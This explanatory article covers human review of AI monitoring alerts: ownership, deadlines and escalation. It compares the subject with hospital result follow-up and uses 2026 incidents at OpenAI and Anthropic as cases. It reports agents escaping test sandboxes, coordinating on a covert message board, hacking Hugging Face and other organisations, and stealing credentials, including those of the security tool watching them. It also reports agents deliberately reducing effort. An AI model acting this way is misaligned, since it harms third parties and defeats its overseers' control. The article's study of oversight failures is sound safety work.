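# Human review of automated AI monitoring alerts: handoffs, ownership and failure modes

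## From an automated flag to a human decision

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly let their systems work as agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Nobody can read everything these agents do, so the companies use other software to watch them. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* describes monitoring as following what an agent does while it works, not only checking the result at the end.

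A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that examines another system's activity and flags whatever looks wrong. A flag meant for a person is an alert, and the person who must read it and decide what to do is a reviewer. Human review covers who gets the alert, how soon, with what evidence and with what power to intervene.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which drew wide attention to the subject. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which by late October covered all internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. Wider monitoring produces more alerts, and a person still has to read each one and act on it.

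### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its engineers use every day. These agents are sensitive because they can access some company systems and inspect the code and documentation behind OpenAI's safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. It receives the whole conversation, including messages from the user, developer and agent, tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text a model produces as it works through a problem. It looks for conduct that doesn't fit what the user wanted or that breaks the company's security and compliance rules.

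The monitor checks sessions within 30 minutes of their end. It gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity grade and alerts investigators. OpenAI reserves the top grade for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues a hidden plan. Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the top grade, and about 1,000 received a moderate one. Members of the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed those. Many of them were red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour to see what would happen.

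That works out to six or seven moderate alerts a day, from fewer than one session in ten thousand, which is not a heavy load for two teams. It is harder to tell how much the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can only report what they notice, so we can learn little from this about conduct that both missed. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The figures cover the time from the end of a session to the automated check, but not how long an alert then waited for a reviewer or how often the reviewer was right.

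### The path of an alert

An alert has to pass through seven steps: detection, routing, receipt, acknowledgement, judgement, action and closure. Software does most of the first two and people do most of the rest, though this division has been changing.

The timing of an automated check limits what human reviewers can do, because a monitor that runs after a session has ended can only flag actions the agent has already taken. By October 2026, OpenAI was checking its coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work to free up memory, and the company was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). IT Brief UK noted that faster checks could eventually allow OpenAI to examine an action before the agent takes it.

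Detection had also come to involve several steps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a stage headed "Human response". Classifiers that need little compute screen the model's internal activity, a reviewing model looks at recent conversation and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a last layer compares the conversation with network logs and other records before it alerts anyone. Coding sessions skip the classifiers and start with the reviewing model. Each layer reduces how much people have to read, but it can also discard a real problem without alerting a reviewer who might disagree.

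Routing means choosing who receives an alert, usually by a rule written in advance. In March, alerts went to the two OpenAI teams. The October system sends cases that may need intervention to security staff and separates them from behaviour that researchers may want to study. Other arrangements send alerts outside the security organisation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long-running session and alerts the user who started it, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When outside customers use OpenAI's most capable models, the company does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers, but business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

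The rule also determines whether an alert joins a queue for someone to open later or triggers a page, which interrupts a named person immediately and can come at any hour. The people who answer pages are on call, meaning they must respond during a set period, often from home. Pages can disrupt sleep, and false alarms make people less willing to respond, so companies limit paging. As of 29 October 2026, only alerts from frontier training, the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, could page someone at any hour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The company limited pages for other traffic to working hours and had switched them off for internal traffic from its Codex coding agents. OpenAI monitors all of that internal traffic, but an alert about a coding session presumably waits until someone opens the queue.

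An alert is received when it arrives where a particular person can see it. When paging is on, OpenAI's high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first flag, NDTV Profit reported. An alert that reaches a team may still not get an owner at this step, meaning one person who is answerable for it until somebody closes it or formally takes it over. A careful arrangement also names a backup, who becomes the owner if the first person does not answer. Passing an alert on in this way, because time has run out or the matter is serious, is called escalation.

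The next step is acknowledgement, a recorded sign that someone has opened the alert. It is easy to collect but also easy to overrate, since a person can acknowledge an alert and then do nothing about it. The time when someone starts work on the alert is a better measure. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is a good result, but OpenAI keeps its round-the-clock paging for work like training runs, so the incident is little evidence of how quickly anyone would look at a coding session flagged on a Sunday.

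The reviewer reads the evidence and chooses a disposition, the recorded decision that closes an alert (false alarm, watch, or stop). Knowing whether the agent was allowed to do something is often harder than seeing what it did. Chetan Arora, who works on software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." He was referring to organisations that deploy agents without writing down what the agents may and may not do. Arora would treat it as a red flag if an agent met a refusal and then tried another way, but without a written limit on the agent's authority, reviewers will disagree about whether the log shows an intrusion or persistence. When the reviewer is the user, as in OpenAI's arrangement for long-running sessions, they know best what the task was but also want it finished.

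The person who reads alerts is not always the person who can stop a training run. The halt itself has become very fast. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central service called Control Room, which can halt any research job. Before a model produces output, the program running it requests permission from the service, which refuses if someone has stopped the job. The halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. That is OpenAI's own figure. If it is roughly right, almost all the remaining delay is between the flag and the decision, while a person notices the alert, reads it and decides what to do.

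Closure means recording the disposition and telling whoever needs to know. An alert with no disposition by its deadline is an unreviewed alert, so this category exists only where someone has set a deadline. An alert still open at the end of a shift needs a handoff, the transfer of open alerts and responsibility for them to the next person. Diario TI reported that OpenAI is working on a further safeguard for critical alerts, which would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismisses the alert within 30 minutes. A rule that halts the monitored activity unless a person clears the alert in time is called a default stop.

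### How alerts get lost

An alert can fail at any of these steps, and the failures differ enough to need separate names. The illustrations here are invented.

- The alert reaches nobody. The routing rule sends it to the inbox of an engineer who left the company in May.

- It waits unread. The monitor raises it at eleven on Friday night, and the first reviewer opens the queue at nine on Monday.

- It falls between two shifts. The day reviewer wants to check one more log before deciding and goes home at six; the evening reviewer's list starts with alerts raised after six.

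- Each recipient leaves it to another. Eight people get the same message, and each supposes that one of the other seven has opened the logs.

- A reviewer reads it and wrongly dismisses it. "Red team again," she writes, and closes it, a week after the red team finished its exercise.

- The reviewer decides correctly, but the people who could act do not hear of it. He marks the alert "stop" in a tracker that the engineers running the job never open.

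A company can find some of these failures by listing every alert that is past its deadline with no recorded decision. The list will include alerts that went to an unmonitored inbox, sat in a queue, were lost between shifts, or were shared among eight people with no clear owner. It will miss two other failures because those alerts are marked closed, so an empty list doesn't rule them out. The first is a wrong dismissal, which has the same kind of record as a correct one and can only be found by reviewing closed alerts. The second is a "stop" decision that never reached the engineers, which the company can find by comparing the tracker with the jobs still running.

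The right remedy depends on the mix of failures. Hiring a night reviewer won't help if the routing rule sends the alert to a former employee, and requiring a second person to sign off on dismissals won't help if nobody has opened the alert.

### Why hospitals are the comparison

Few AI companies have published what happens to alerts after a monitor raises them. Hospitals have faced the same problem for decades. Laboratories, scanners and bedside alarms produce findings at all hours, for clinicians who work in shifts, look after many patients and are often elsewhere when a finding arrives. Researchers have also counted the findings that clinicians missed, which makes medicine the best-studied comparison.

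*Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* (Wright, Lennox and colleagues, 2020) drew on earlier reviews covering 152 studies and added interviews with five practitioners and a panel of 15 members of the public. One of those reviews, by Kwan and Singh, describes the challenge as ensuring that test results are sent, received, acknowledged and acted upon. An AI alert follows the same path, with a reviewer's judgement added in the middle.

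The figures in the review vary in how much they can support. In a survey of clinicians in one network of practices, 83% reported delays in receiving results, and 41% were satisfied with how their practice managed them. Among 1,325 malpractice claims in the United States, communication failures featured in 23% of the radiology cases, but people who sue are not representative of all patients. The review's figure of up to 75% of test results missed in emergency departments is a maximum, not a typical rate. The most informative study traced abnormal scan results from outpatient clinics that had received no timely follow-up at four weeks, and found that nearly all led to further tests or treatment. OpenAI's March figures do not cover what became of alerts that reviewers were slow to take up.

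The interviews describe daily work more closely and include several of the failures listed above. Clinicians gave no consistent answer about who must follow up a result: the doctor who ordered the test, the radiologist who read it or the patient's regular doctor. They also couldn't say when that responsibility ends, such as whether an emergency doctor is still responsible after sending a result to the family practice. Patients leave the emergency department before the final report arrives. When a radiologist revises a first reading, the correction may not reach the clinician who has already begun treatment, which is an example of the right decision not reaching the person who could act on it. Phoning clinicians about every abnormal radiology result would be impractical, because it could mean a call for up to 80% of the tests performed.

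Hospitals have measured the problem, but they have weaker evidence on how to fix it. Wright and colleagues found support for checklists, training and automatic email notices, but weak evidence that information technology improves patient outcomes.

### Five views of the remedy

Proposals for AI monitoring differ over which step most needs repair. One is to give every alert a named owner and a deadline, with a backup who takes over if the owner does not answer. Another is to fix the change of shift, so that outgoing reviewers follow a set procedure to hand over each open alert and the responsibility for it. A third is to send reviewers fewer alerts and raise precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real problems. A fourth is to staff a review desk through nights and weekends, so that someone is on duty whenever an alert arrives. The last is a default stop, under which the AI system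 halts when nobody answers in time.

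## What happened to warnings inside AI companies in 2026

Which of these remedies would help depends on where real alerts got lost, and OpenAI has published the fullest record of this. Two OpenAI documents dated 26 August 2026 cover the break-in at Hugging Face: the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are the company's account of its own conduct. They give times to the minute for many of the agents' actions but only dates for most of the human ones.

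The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment that should have had no route to the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect what the models could do. The agents reached the internet anyway and searched it for ways to pass. OpenAI gives dates without weekdays, so the weekdays here come from a calendar.

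### Late May: a team notices

The first warning came during training, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in a software service that many agents shared. Other agents left notes too, and the service became a message board, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Around 26 May, an internal team saw that an agent was using the board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

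OpenAI has disclosed little else about that observation. It has not named the team, or said whom the team told or whether anyone made a decision. In a later search, the company traced the first stray file to 20 April, but the May observation appears to be the earliest sign that anyone at OpenAI saw at the time.

People noticed this behaviour, not a monitor, which may partly explain why the warning led to no action. An automated alert has a routing rule, even if a poor one, but a colleague who notices something sends it wherever they think to, usually with no deadline. This failure most resembles cases where someone interprets a warning correctly but the conclusion never reaches the people who could act on it, though the team here may not have reached a conclusion.

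### Saturday 27 June: an alert read and dismissed

A month later, on Saturday 27 June, a security tool did raise an alert when something swept OpenAI's internal research network, checking many machines for open connections. Responders traced the sweep to agents taking the ExploitGym test. They also learned that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way to move further into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop.

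Someone investigated this alert and found two of the facts that later mattered most. It belongs with the alerts that reviewers read but wrongly dismiss.

OpenAI has not explained the advice. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. That gap matters most for this decision. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym exists to elicit hacking, so a reviewer who traces suspicious activity back to it seems to have found a harmless source, like a reviewer who traces an alert to the red team.

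The on-call staff may also have had no written rule telling them to treat messages between separate agents as serious. In August, OpenAI said it was developing triggers for escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary. This suggests staff did not have such triggers in June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI has not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff had any stated limit to compare the behaviour with.

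It is also unclear whether they could have stopped the test themselves. OpenAI used the word "advised", which suggests that the decision was someone else's. The company has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

When they gave the advice, the responders knew that the agents had stepped outside the arrangement OpenAI intended, which is a fair reason to pause a test, but they may not have known how far the agents had gone. Agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service the day before, on Friday 26 June, and the technical report mentions responders finding signs of this only on 5 July. A longer investigation on the Saturday might have found those signs. OpenAI doesn't say which records the responders checked, so the investigation may have been as much at fault as the judgement that followed it.

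The timeline of key technical events at the end of the technical report lists what agents did on 26 and 29 June, but not the alert of 27 June or the advice that followed. The blog post doesn't mention the alert at all, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports it near the top. Nobody outside the company can work out how long the alert went unreviewed or how long the responders spent on it.

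### Independence Day weekend: a prompt repair of the wrong thing

Late on Saturday 4 July 2026, Independence Day in the US, heavy activity by the agents brought down the shared service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on Sunday. According to the timeline, responders identified unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC (12:50 p.m. at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters). This time they found an unauthorised account and other changes that pointed to administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on Monday, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaw on Monday.

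The responders repaired the software quickly over a holiday weekend, but did not establish why agents were attacking it. OpenAI resumed the tests on Tuesday 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on Wednesday, which was still Tuesday afternoon in San Francisco, and they had a new message board by the end of Wednesday.

OpenAI explains in the technical report that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." Taken literally, this means those leaders did not know the board existed. Yet on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. At least two groups knew about the board, and neither got that information to the people who decided when testing could resume, or at least to those leading the response.

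An ordinary handoff would probably not have prevented this, although it looks like a handoff failure. Once the on-call staff had advised that the test could go on, there may have been no open alert to pass to the next person. To make the connection on 5 July, someone would have had to look up earlier alerts about the same service and read colleagues' notes on one they had dismissed. OpenAI hasn't said whether the responders had such a record or whether anyone searched it.

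Rebuilding the service also cleared the board, which held the plainest evidence of what the agents had been doing. Copies of the messages should have survived in the storage that responders had preserved, but the published account does not mention anyone reading them before the tests restarted.

### 8 to 13 July: nothing to review

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. About 1,200 of them exchanged about 70,000 messages on the new board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to the outside investigators whose findings Forlini summarises. OpenAI reports no alert to any of its staff between 5 July and 19 July.

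Reviewers had nothing to read during these days because the monitors that OpenAI already ran on its coding agents and on many of its main training runs did not cover these tests. The omission is hard to defend in hindsight, since these were tests of hacking ability with other safeguards off. Forlini called the company's monitoring inadequate.

In August, OpenAI said that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By October it had replayed the recorded activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of the replay.

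Even if the figure is right, the replay tests the monitor and can't show what a tired person would have done with its alerts. The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI's staff fourteen days, far more than 30 hours, and they let the test continue. There is some reason to expect staff to respond better to the new alerts. A network sweep needs interpreting, whereas one agent's chain of thought included the sentence "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", which would be difficult to dismiss as routine testing.

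### 16 to 21 July: discovery

OpenAI's next warning came from Hugging Face, which announced on Thursday 16 July that it had suffered a break-in and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. On Friday, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI yet suspected its agents, although its responders had spent the first weekend of the month cleaning up after agents that had taken over an internal service.

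At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, the security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the same shared service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC. In those five and a half hours, agents gained access to 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The timeline does not show when a person first opened the alert, so it is unclear whether the delay was mostly waiting or mostly investigation, which a company would need to know to shorten it.

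On Monday 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were looking at the same event. OpenAI disclosed its part in the event on Tuesday.

Of all the warnings, people handled this one best. They stopped the runs based on the internal activity alone, before they knew about any link with Hugging Face. But halting the model behind the attack took days. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, stopped the remaining training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The 35-second halt that the company described in November would have removed much of that delay once somebody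 had decided to use it.

### Weekends

All three automated alerts fell on weekends: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. The break-in also began on a Saturday. If alerts fell on random days, all three would land on a weekend about one time in 43. But these alerts were not independent, because they came from the same series of tests and the one on 5 July followed a crash that the agents had caused. It is also often possible to find some pattern in three dates by looking for one.

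OpenAI does not blame weekends or staffing. People read each of the three alerts, and the quickest repair came on a public holiday weekend. If the timing mattered, it probably did so indirectly. For example, the team that had seen the message board in May may have been off work when on-call staff were assessing it in June. The published record doesn't include who was on duty.

By contrast, a person took up the alert from the September training run within minutes, although it also came at a weekend. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the event to 20 September, a Sunday. But by then alerts from such runs could page staff at any hour, and those staff had just been through the events of July.

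### What outsiders could establish

OpenAI invited three independent investigators to its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why, but does not examine OpenAI's staff. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, its planned fixes and checking the claims in OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not see before publication. The agreed period began on 26 June, a day before the dismissed alert, but virtually all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

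There is therefore some outside confirmation of the agents' behaviour but none of the on-call decision. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since argued for more thorough investigations, in which investigators could interview staff as well as access the models and complete transcripts. Understanding the June decision would require interviews, because an agent's transcript can show what the responders could have found, but not what they thought when they found it.

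Journalists have filled part of the gap, mostly through unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report from July, cites four people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that the company often runs several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Heavy workload, unlike poor judgement or lost messages, would be a reason to have fewer alerts or more reviewers. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. The August documents confirmed the outline of the story, including the week that passed before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, but they don't address the workload.

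A more serious account concerns warnings about the monitoring itself. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article from September, describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that no extra precautions followed is based on the accounts of the employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. It is still unknown whether the team that noticed the message board in May used one of those channels.

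If the newspaper describes the emails accurately, they also help to explain what happened in June. On-call staff who know that their executives want testing finished quickly will need stronger evidence before they advise stopping a test, though this is a guess about their motives. Better alerting alone would not remove such pressure.

In August, OpenAI conceded that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs "also contributed to this incident". Its technical report says some early signals *could* have triggered an earlier response, while an otherwise similar sentence in the blog post published the same day says *should*. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) goes further. Its reading fits the alerts of 27 June and 5 July well, but it fits the week of the break-in less well, because there was no alert to respond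 to.

More evidence may come from the courts and regulators. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating the incident, and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. A state investigation could compel OpenAI to hand over tickets and messages from that Saturday, which METR could not do.

### Anthropic: a filter that left nothing to review

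Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a periodic Risk Report on the dangers of its systems. The 14 August 2026 edition describes a failure that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the most serious thing in the document, ahead of the company's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low.

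About 50,000 contractors chat with Anthropic's models and give feedback on the answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to block exchanges that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifier for biological risks did not work on the contractors' conversations. Someone had used a setting intended for internal tests, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifier would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing from it.

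The usual ways of losing an alert don't apply to a disconnected monitor, because it never produces one. Its queue stays empty, which looks the same as a quiet period, whereas an unread queue grows and somebody may eventually ask about it. Anthropic's risk assessment didn't catch the disconnection either, because the previous Risk Report, in February 2026, had left this stream out of its scope.

Afterwards, Anthropic had one of its models scan the stored conversations, and staff checked by hand 62 high-risk ones unrelated to red-teaming. They found no misuse that gave anyone practical help towards an attack. This is reassuring, though it depends on how good the scan was. A working classifier would probably have flagged at least a few of 133 million conversations, so months without a single flag were a sign that something was wrong. Occasionally sending a planted example through the system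 and checking that it reached a reviewer would also have exposed the fault.

The same Risk Report also describes a case in which AI agents reduced their effort on their work. People at Anthropic noticed after three days, compared with eleven months in the other case, but three days would still be a long time for an agent that finishes hundreds of tasks a day.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's report somewhat reassuring, provided it did not leave out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. The same caveat applies to every case in this field, because we know about these failures through companies publishing them or someone outside the company being hurt. A company with a clean record may have looked less carefully.

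### Anthropic's tests and an Australian portal

Anthropic's models also broke into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company learned of the breaches in July, and acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months without anyone looking for it. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and then alerts a person.

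Google and Meta, like Anthropic, looked again at their records. Both have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, DT Next reports. Reviewing old records after another company's accident takes little effort, and in this case it found incidents that the original monitoring had missed.

In another OpenAI case, the delay continued after the company knew about the problem. In June, one of its agents was active on an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. At least a month passed before OpenAI discovered the activity, but because only the months are given, it could have notified the government anywhere from a day to almost two months after that. The dates also don't show whether an alert waited unread in June or no monitor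 flagged the activity.

Notification is part of closing an alert, but engineers can easily think a case is finished once they have stopped the agent and fixed the fault. The people who run the portal may have their own logs to check and users to inform, and they can't start until somebody tells them.

### The delays side by side

Times are in UTC. Where the table has "not published", the delay may have been short or long.

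| Case | First signal | First human decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, message board in training | About Tuesday 26 May: an internal team sees it | Not published | None published before July |
| OpenAI, network sweep | Saturday 27 June: security tool raises an alert | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop; time not published | Test continues |
| OpenAI, shared service fails | Sunday 5 July: monitoring raises an alert | Responders open a security incident, 19:50 | Service rebuilt by 01:16 on Monday; tests resume on Tuesday 7 July |
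| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | Thursday 16 July: Hugging Face announces it | Friday 17 July: OpenAI makes contact as a customer | Link found on Monday 20 July; public disclosure on Tuesday |
| OpenAI, unusual account activity | Sunday 19 July, 12:03: security tool raises an alert | Not published; no later than 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| OpenAI, September training run | Sunday 20 September: monitor flags it within 15 minutes | A person starts reviewing three minutes later | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |
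| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June: the event itself; first alert not published | August: OpenAI knows of it | September: OpenAI tells the Australian government |
| Anthropic, contractor conversations | None from May 2025 to April 2026, because the record of flags was off | Not published | Stored conversations scanned and 62 checked by hand |
| Anthropic, reduced effort by agents | Day the behaviour began | Noticed after three days | Not published |
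| Anthropic, break-ins during tests | From April 2026: the events themselves | July 2026: investigation after OpenAI's disclosure | Tests paused; new classifier blocks escape attempts and alerts a person |

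## Giving every alert a named owner and a deadline

Two groups at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board before the July break-in, but little followed. A natural explanation is that no particular person was responsible for turning the warning into a decision. People who want named owners and deadlines argue that an alert sent to a whole team can go unanswered without anyone having neglected a duty. They also want software to pass the alert on when a deadline is missed, so that this doesn't depend on a colleague's initiative.

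Much of the medical work behind this view comes from Hardeep Singh's group at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Houston. Kwan and Singh, in a review summarised by Wright and colleagues, asked who has to start the follow-up when a scan finds something abnormal. They concluded that software alone would not settle this, and that hospitals would also need policies and perhaps laws on who must notify whom.

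*Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011) draws on six focus groups with 44 staff at two VA centres. One primary care clinician complained about receiving alerts that belonged to surgeons: "everybody expects us to be the backup, and there's really no need." The clinician thought the workload would halve if every department handled its own alerts. The surgeons had an assumed backup who had never agreed to the job, so each side could regard an unread alert as the other's responsibility.

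### One alert from start to finish

In an invented example, a monitor flags a training run at 02:10 on a Sunday because agents have been probing an address outside their environment.

The routing rule looks up the job, finds the team that runs it and checks the duty list, which shows that Priya is on call. She becomes the alert's owner at 02:10, and her name appears on it. Because the rule refers to a role, nobody has to choose an owner in the middle of the night, but it always assigns the alert to a person rather than a whole team.

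The alert's severity sets two deadlines. Priya has until 02:25 to open the evidence and until 02:40 to record a decision. With only the first deadline, she could acknowledge the alert and fall back asleep without recording a decision.

Priya has not opened the alert by 02:25, so the software transfers ownership to Tom, the named backup, and notifies them both. Because the transfer is automatic, Priya doesn't have to admit she needs help, and Tom doesn't have to wonder whether stepping in would offend her. If he doesn't open the alert within 15 minutes either, it goes to a manager with the authority to stop the job.

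Tom reads the logs and records a disposition with his name, the time and his reason. If he chooses "watch", he also has to set a new deadline, since otherwise he could use "watch" to close an alert without deciding anything. He records his reason for whoever gets the next alert about the same job.

A company would need different deadlines for different alerts. A plausible set might look like this:

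| Severity | Open the evidence within | Record a disposition within | If a deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: an agent may have left its environment | 15 minutes, at any hour | 30 minutes | Backup, then a manager who can stop the job |
| Serious: repeated attempts to get round a limit | 2 hours, at any hour | 8 hours | Backup, then the head of the team |
| Moderate: conduct that doesn't fit the user's request | 1 working day | 3 working days | Head of the team, with the alert on a weekly overdue list |

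The right deadline depends on how quickly the harm grows. On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's agents were reaching the company's secrets within hours, yet someone who opened the alert on Monday morning would still have met a deadline of one working day.

Hospitals already use parts of this arrangement. Liebow and colleagues describe automated systems that notify a doctor when a laboratory result suggests immediate danger. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, these systems typically fall back on manual notification.

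A stricter version checks that the action itself was taken, rather than accepting a ticked box. The VA study *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* describes electronic triggers, which are programs that search patient records for missed follow-up. One starts with a urine test showing more than 50 red blood cells in a microscope field, which can be a sign of bladder cancer. It excludes patients who don't need follow-up, such as those with a recent kidney stone. It then looks for a urology visit, a scan or another suitable investigation within 60 days, and flags the patient if it finds none. The equivalent for a decision to stop a training run would be a check that the run had ended.

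Someone, or some system, also has to check for missed deadlines. If a deadline exists only in a policy document, meeting it depends on the memory of the person who has already forgotten the alert. In ordinary practice, this check is often missing. In the survey *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening Test*, 40 of 275 practitioners said their practice automatically alerted them when a patient was overdue for follow-up of an abnormal cervical screen, and 72 said it alerted another member of the team.

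### Leave, departures and alerts that span two teams

Assigning an alert to someone on holiday is worse in one respect than leaving it unassigned, because it looks as if someone is handling it. Teams usually assign new alerts only to people on the duty list, and require a named colleague to accept any open alerts before the owner's leave begins. Shift changes raise the same problem several times a day.

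Clinicians see the need for named owners and deadlines. In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, Wahls and Cram (2007) surveyed primary care staff in a VA network covering Minnesota, Iowa, Nebraska and the Dakotas. Of 198 people, 106 replied, and 37% of those had seen at least one patient in the previous two weeks whose abnormal result had been missed. Clinicians generally received results only through the electronic record, so an absent clinician's results presumably waited in an inbox that colleagues had no reason to open.

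Survey respondents rated how helpful various changes would be, from 1 (very helpful) to 4 (more disruptive than helpful). A standard procedure for handing over results when a clinician is absent or leaves rated best, with an average of 1.58. An easier way to send results letters to patients was effectively tied at 1.59, and an electronic record of when a clinician had viewed a result averaged 1.63. These ratings reflect what respondents thought would help them, and nearly half of those invited didn't answer.

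Permanent departures need a stricter rule than temporary leave, since someone who has left will never clear their queue. A company can set its personnel system to block the closing of an employee's account while that person still owns an open alert or is the only person named in a routing rule. Software can easily check for both conditions, which a manager could easily overlook during someone's last week. Hospitals have a similar problem with test results that arrive after a patient goes home. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* mentions repeated changes of the doctor in charge and trouble identifying who will look after the patient next.

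Alerts that concern two teams are harder to assign. On 5 July, the failing software belonged to OpenAI's research infrastructure, but the agents attacking it were part of a test run by other people. It would have been reasonable for an infrastructure engineer to treat the problem as a broken service and repair it, and for someone running the test to leave the repair to the engineers. The account of that weekend is consistent with both groups doing their own jobs well.

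Singh's research on results sent to two doctors suggests that sending such an alert to both teams can make follow-up less likely. A better rule gives the alert to one owner, who must consult the other team. The owner can be whoever runs the job the agents were doing, since they can explain it and usually stop it. If the owner thinks the alert belongs elsewhere, they keep it until a named person on the other team accepts it. Otherwise the two teams can keep sending it back to each other until the deadline passes.

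### A rule that named the wrong person

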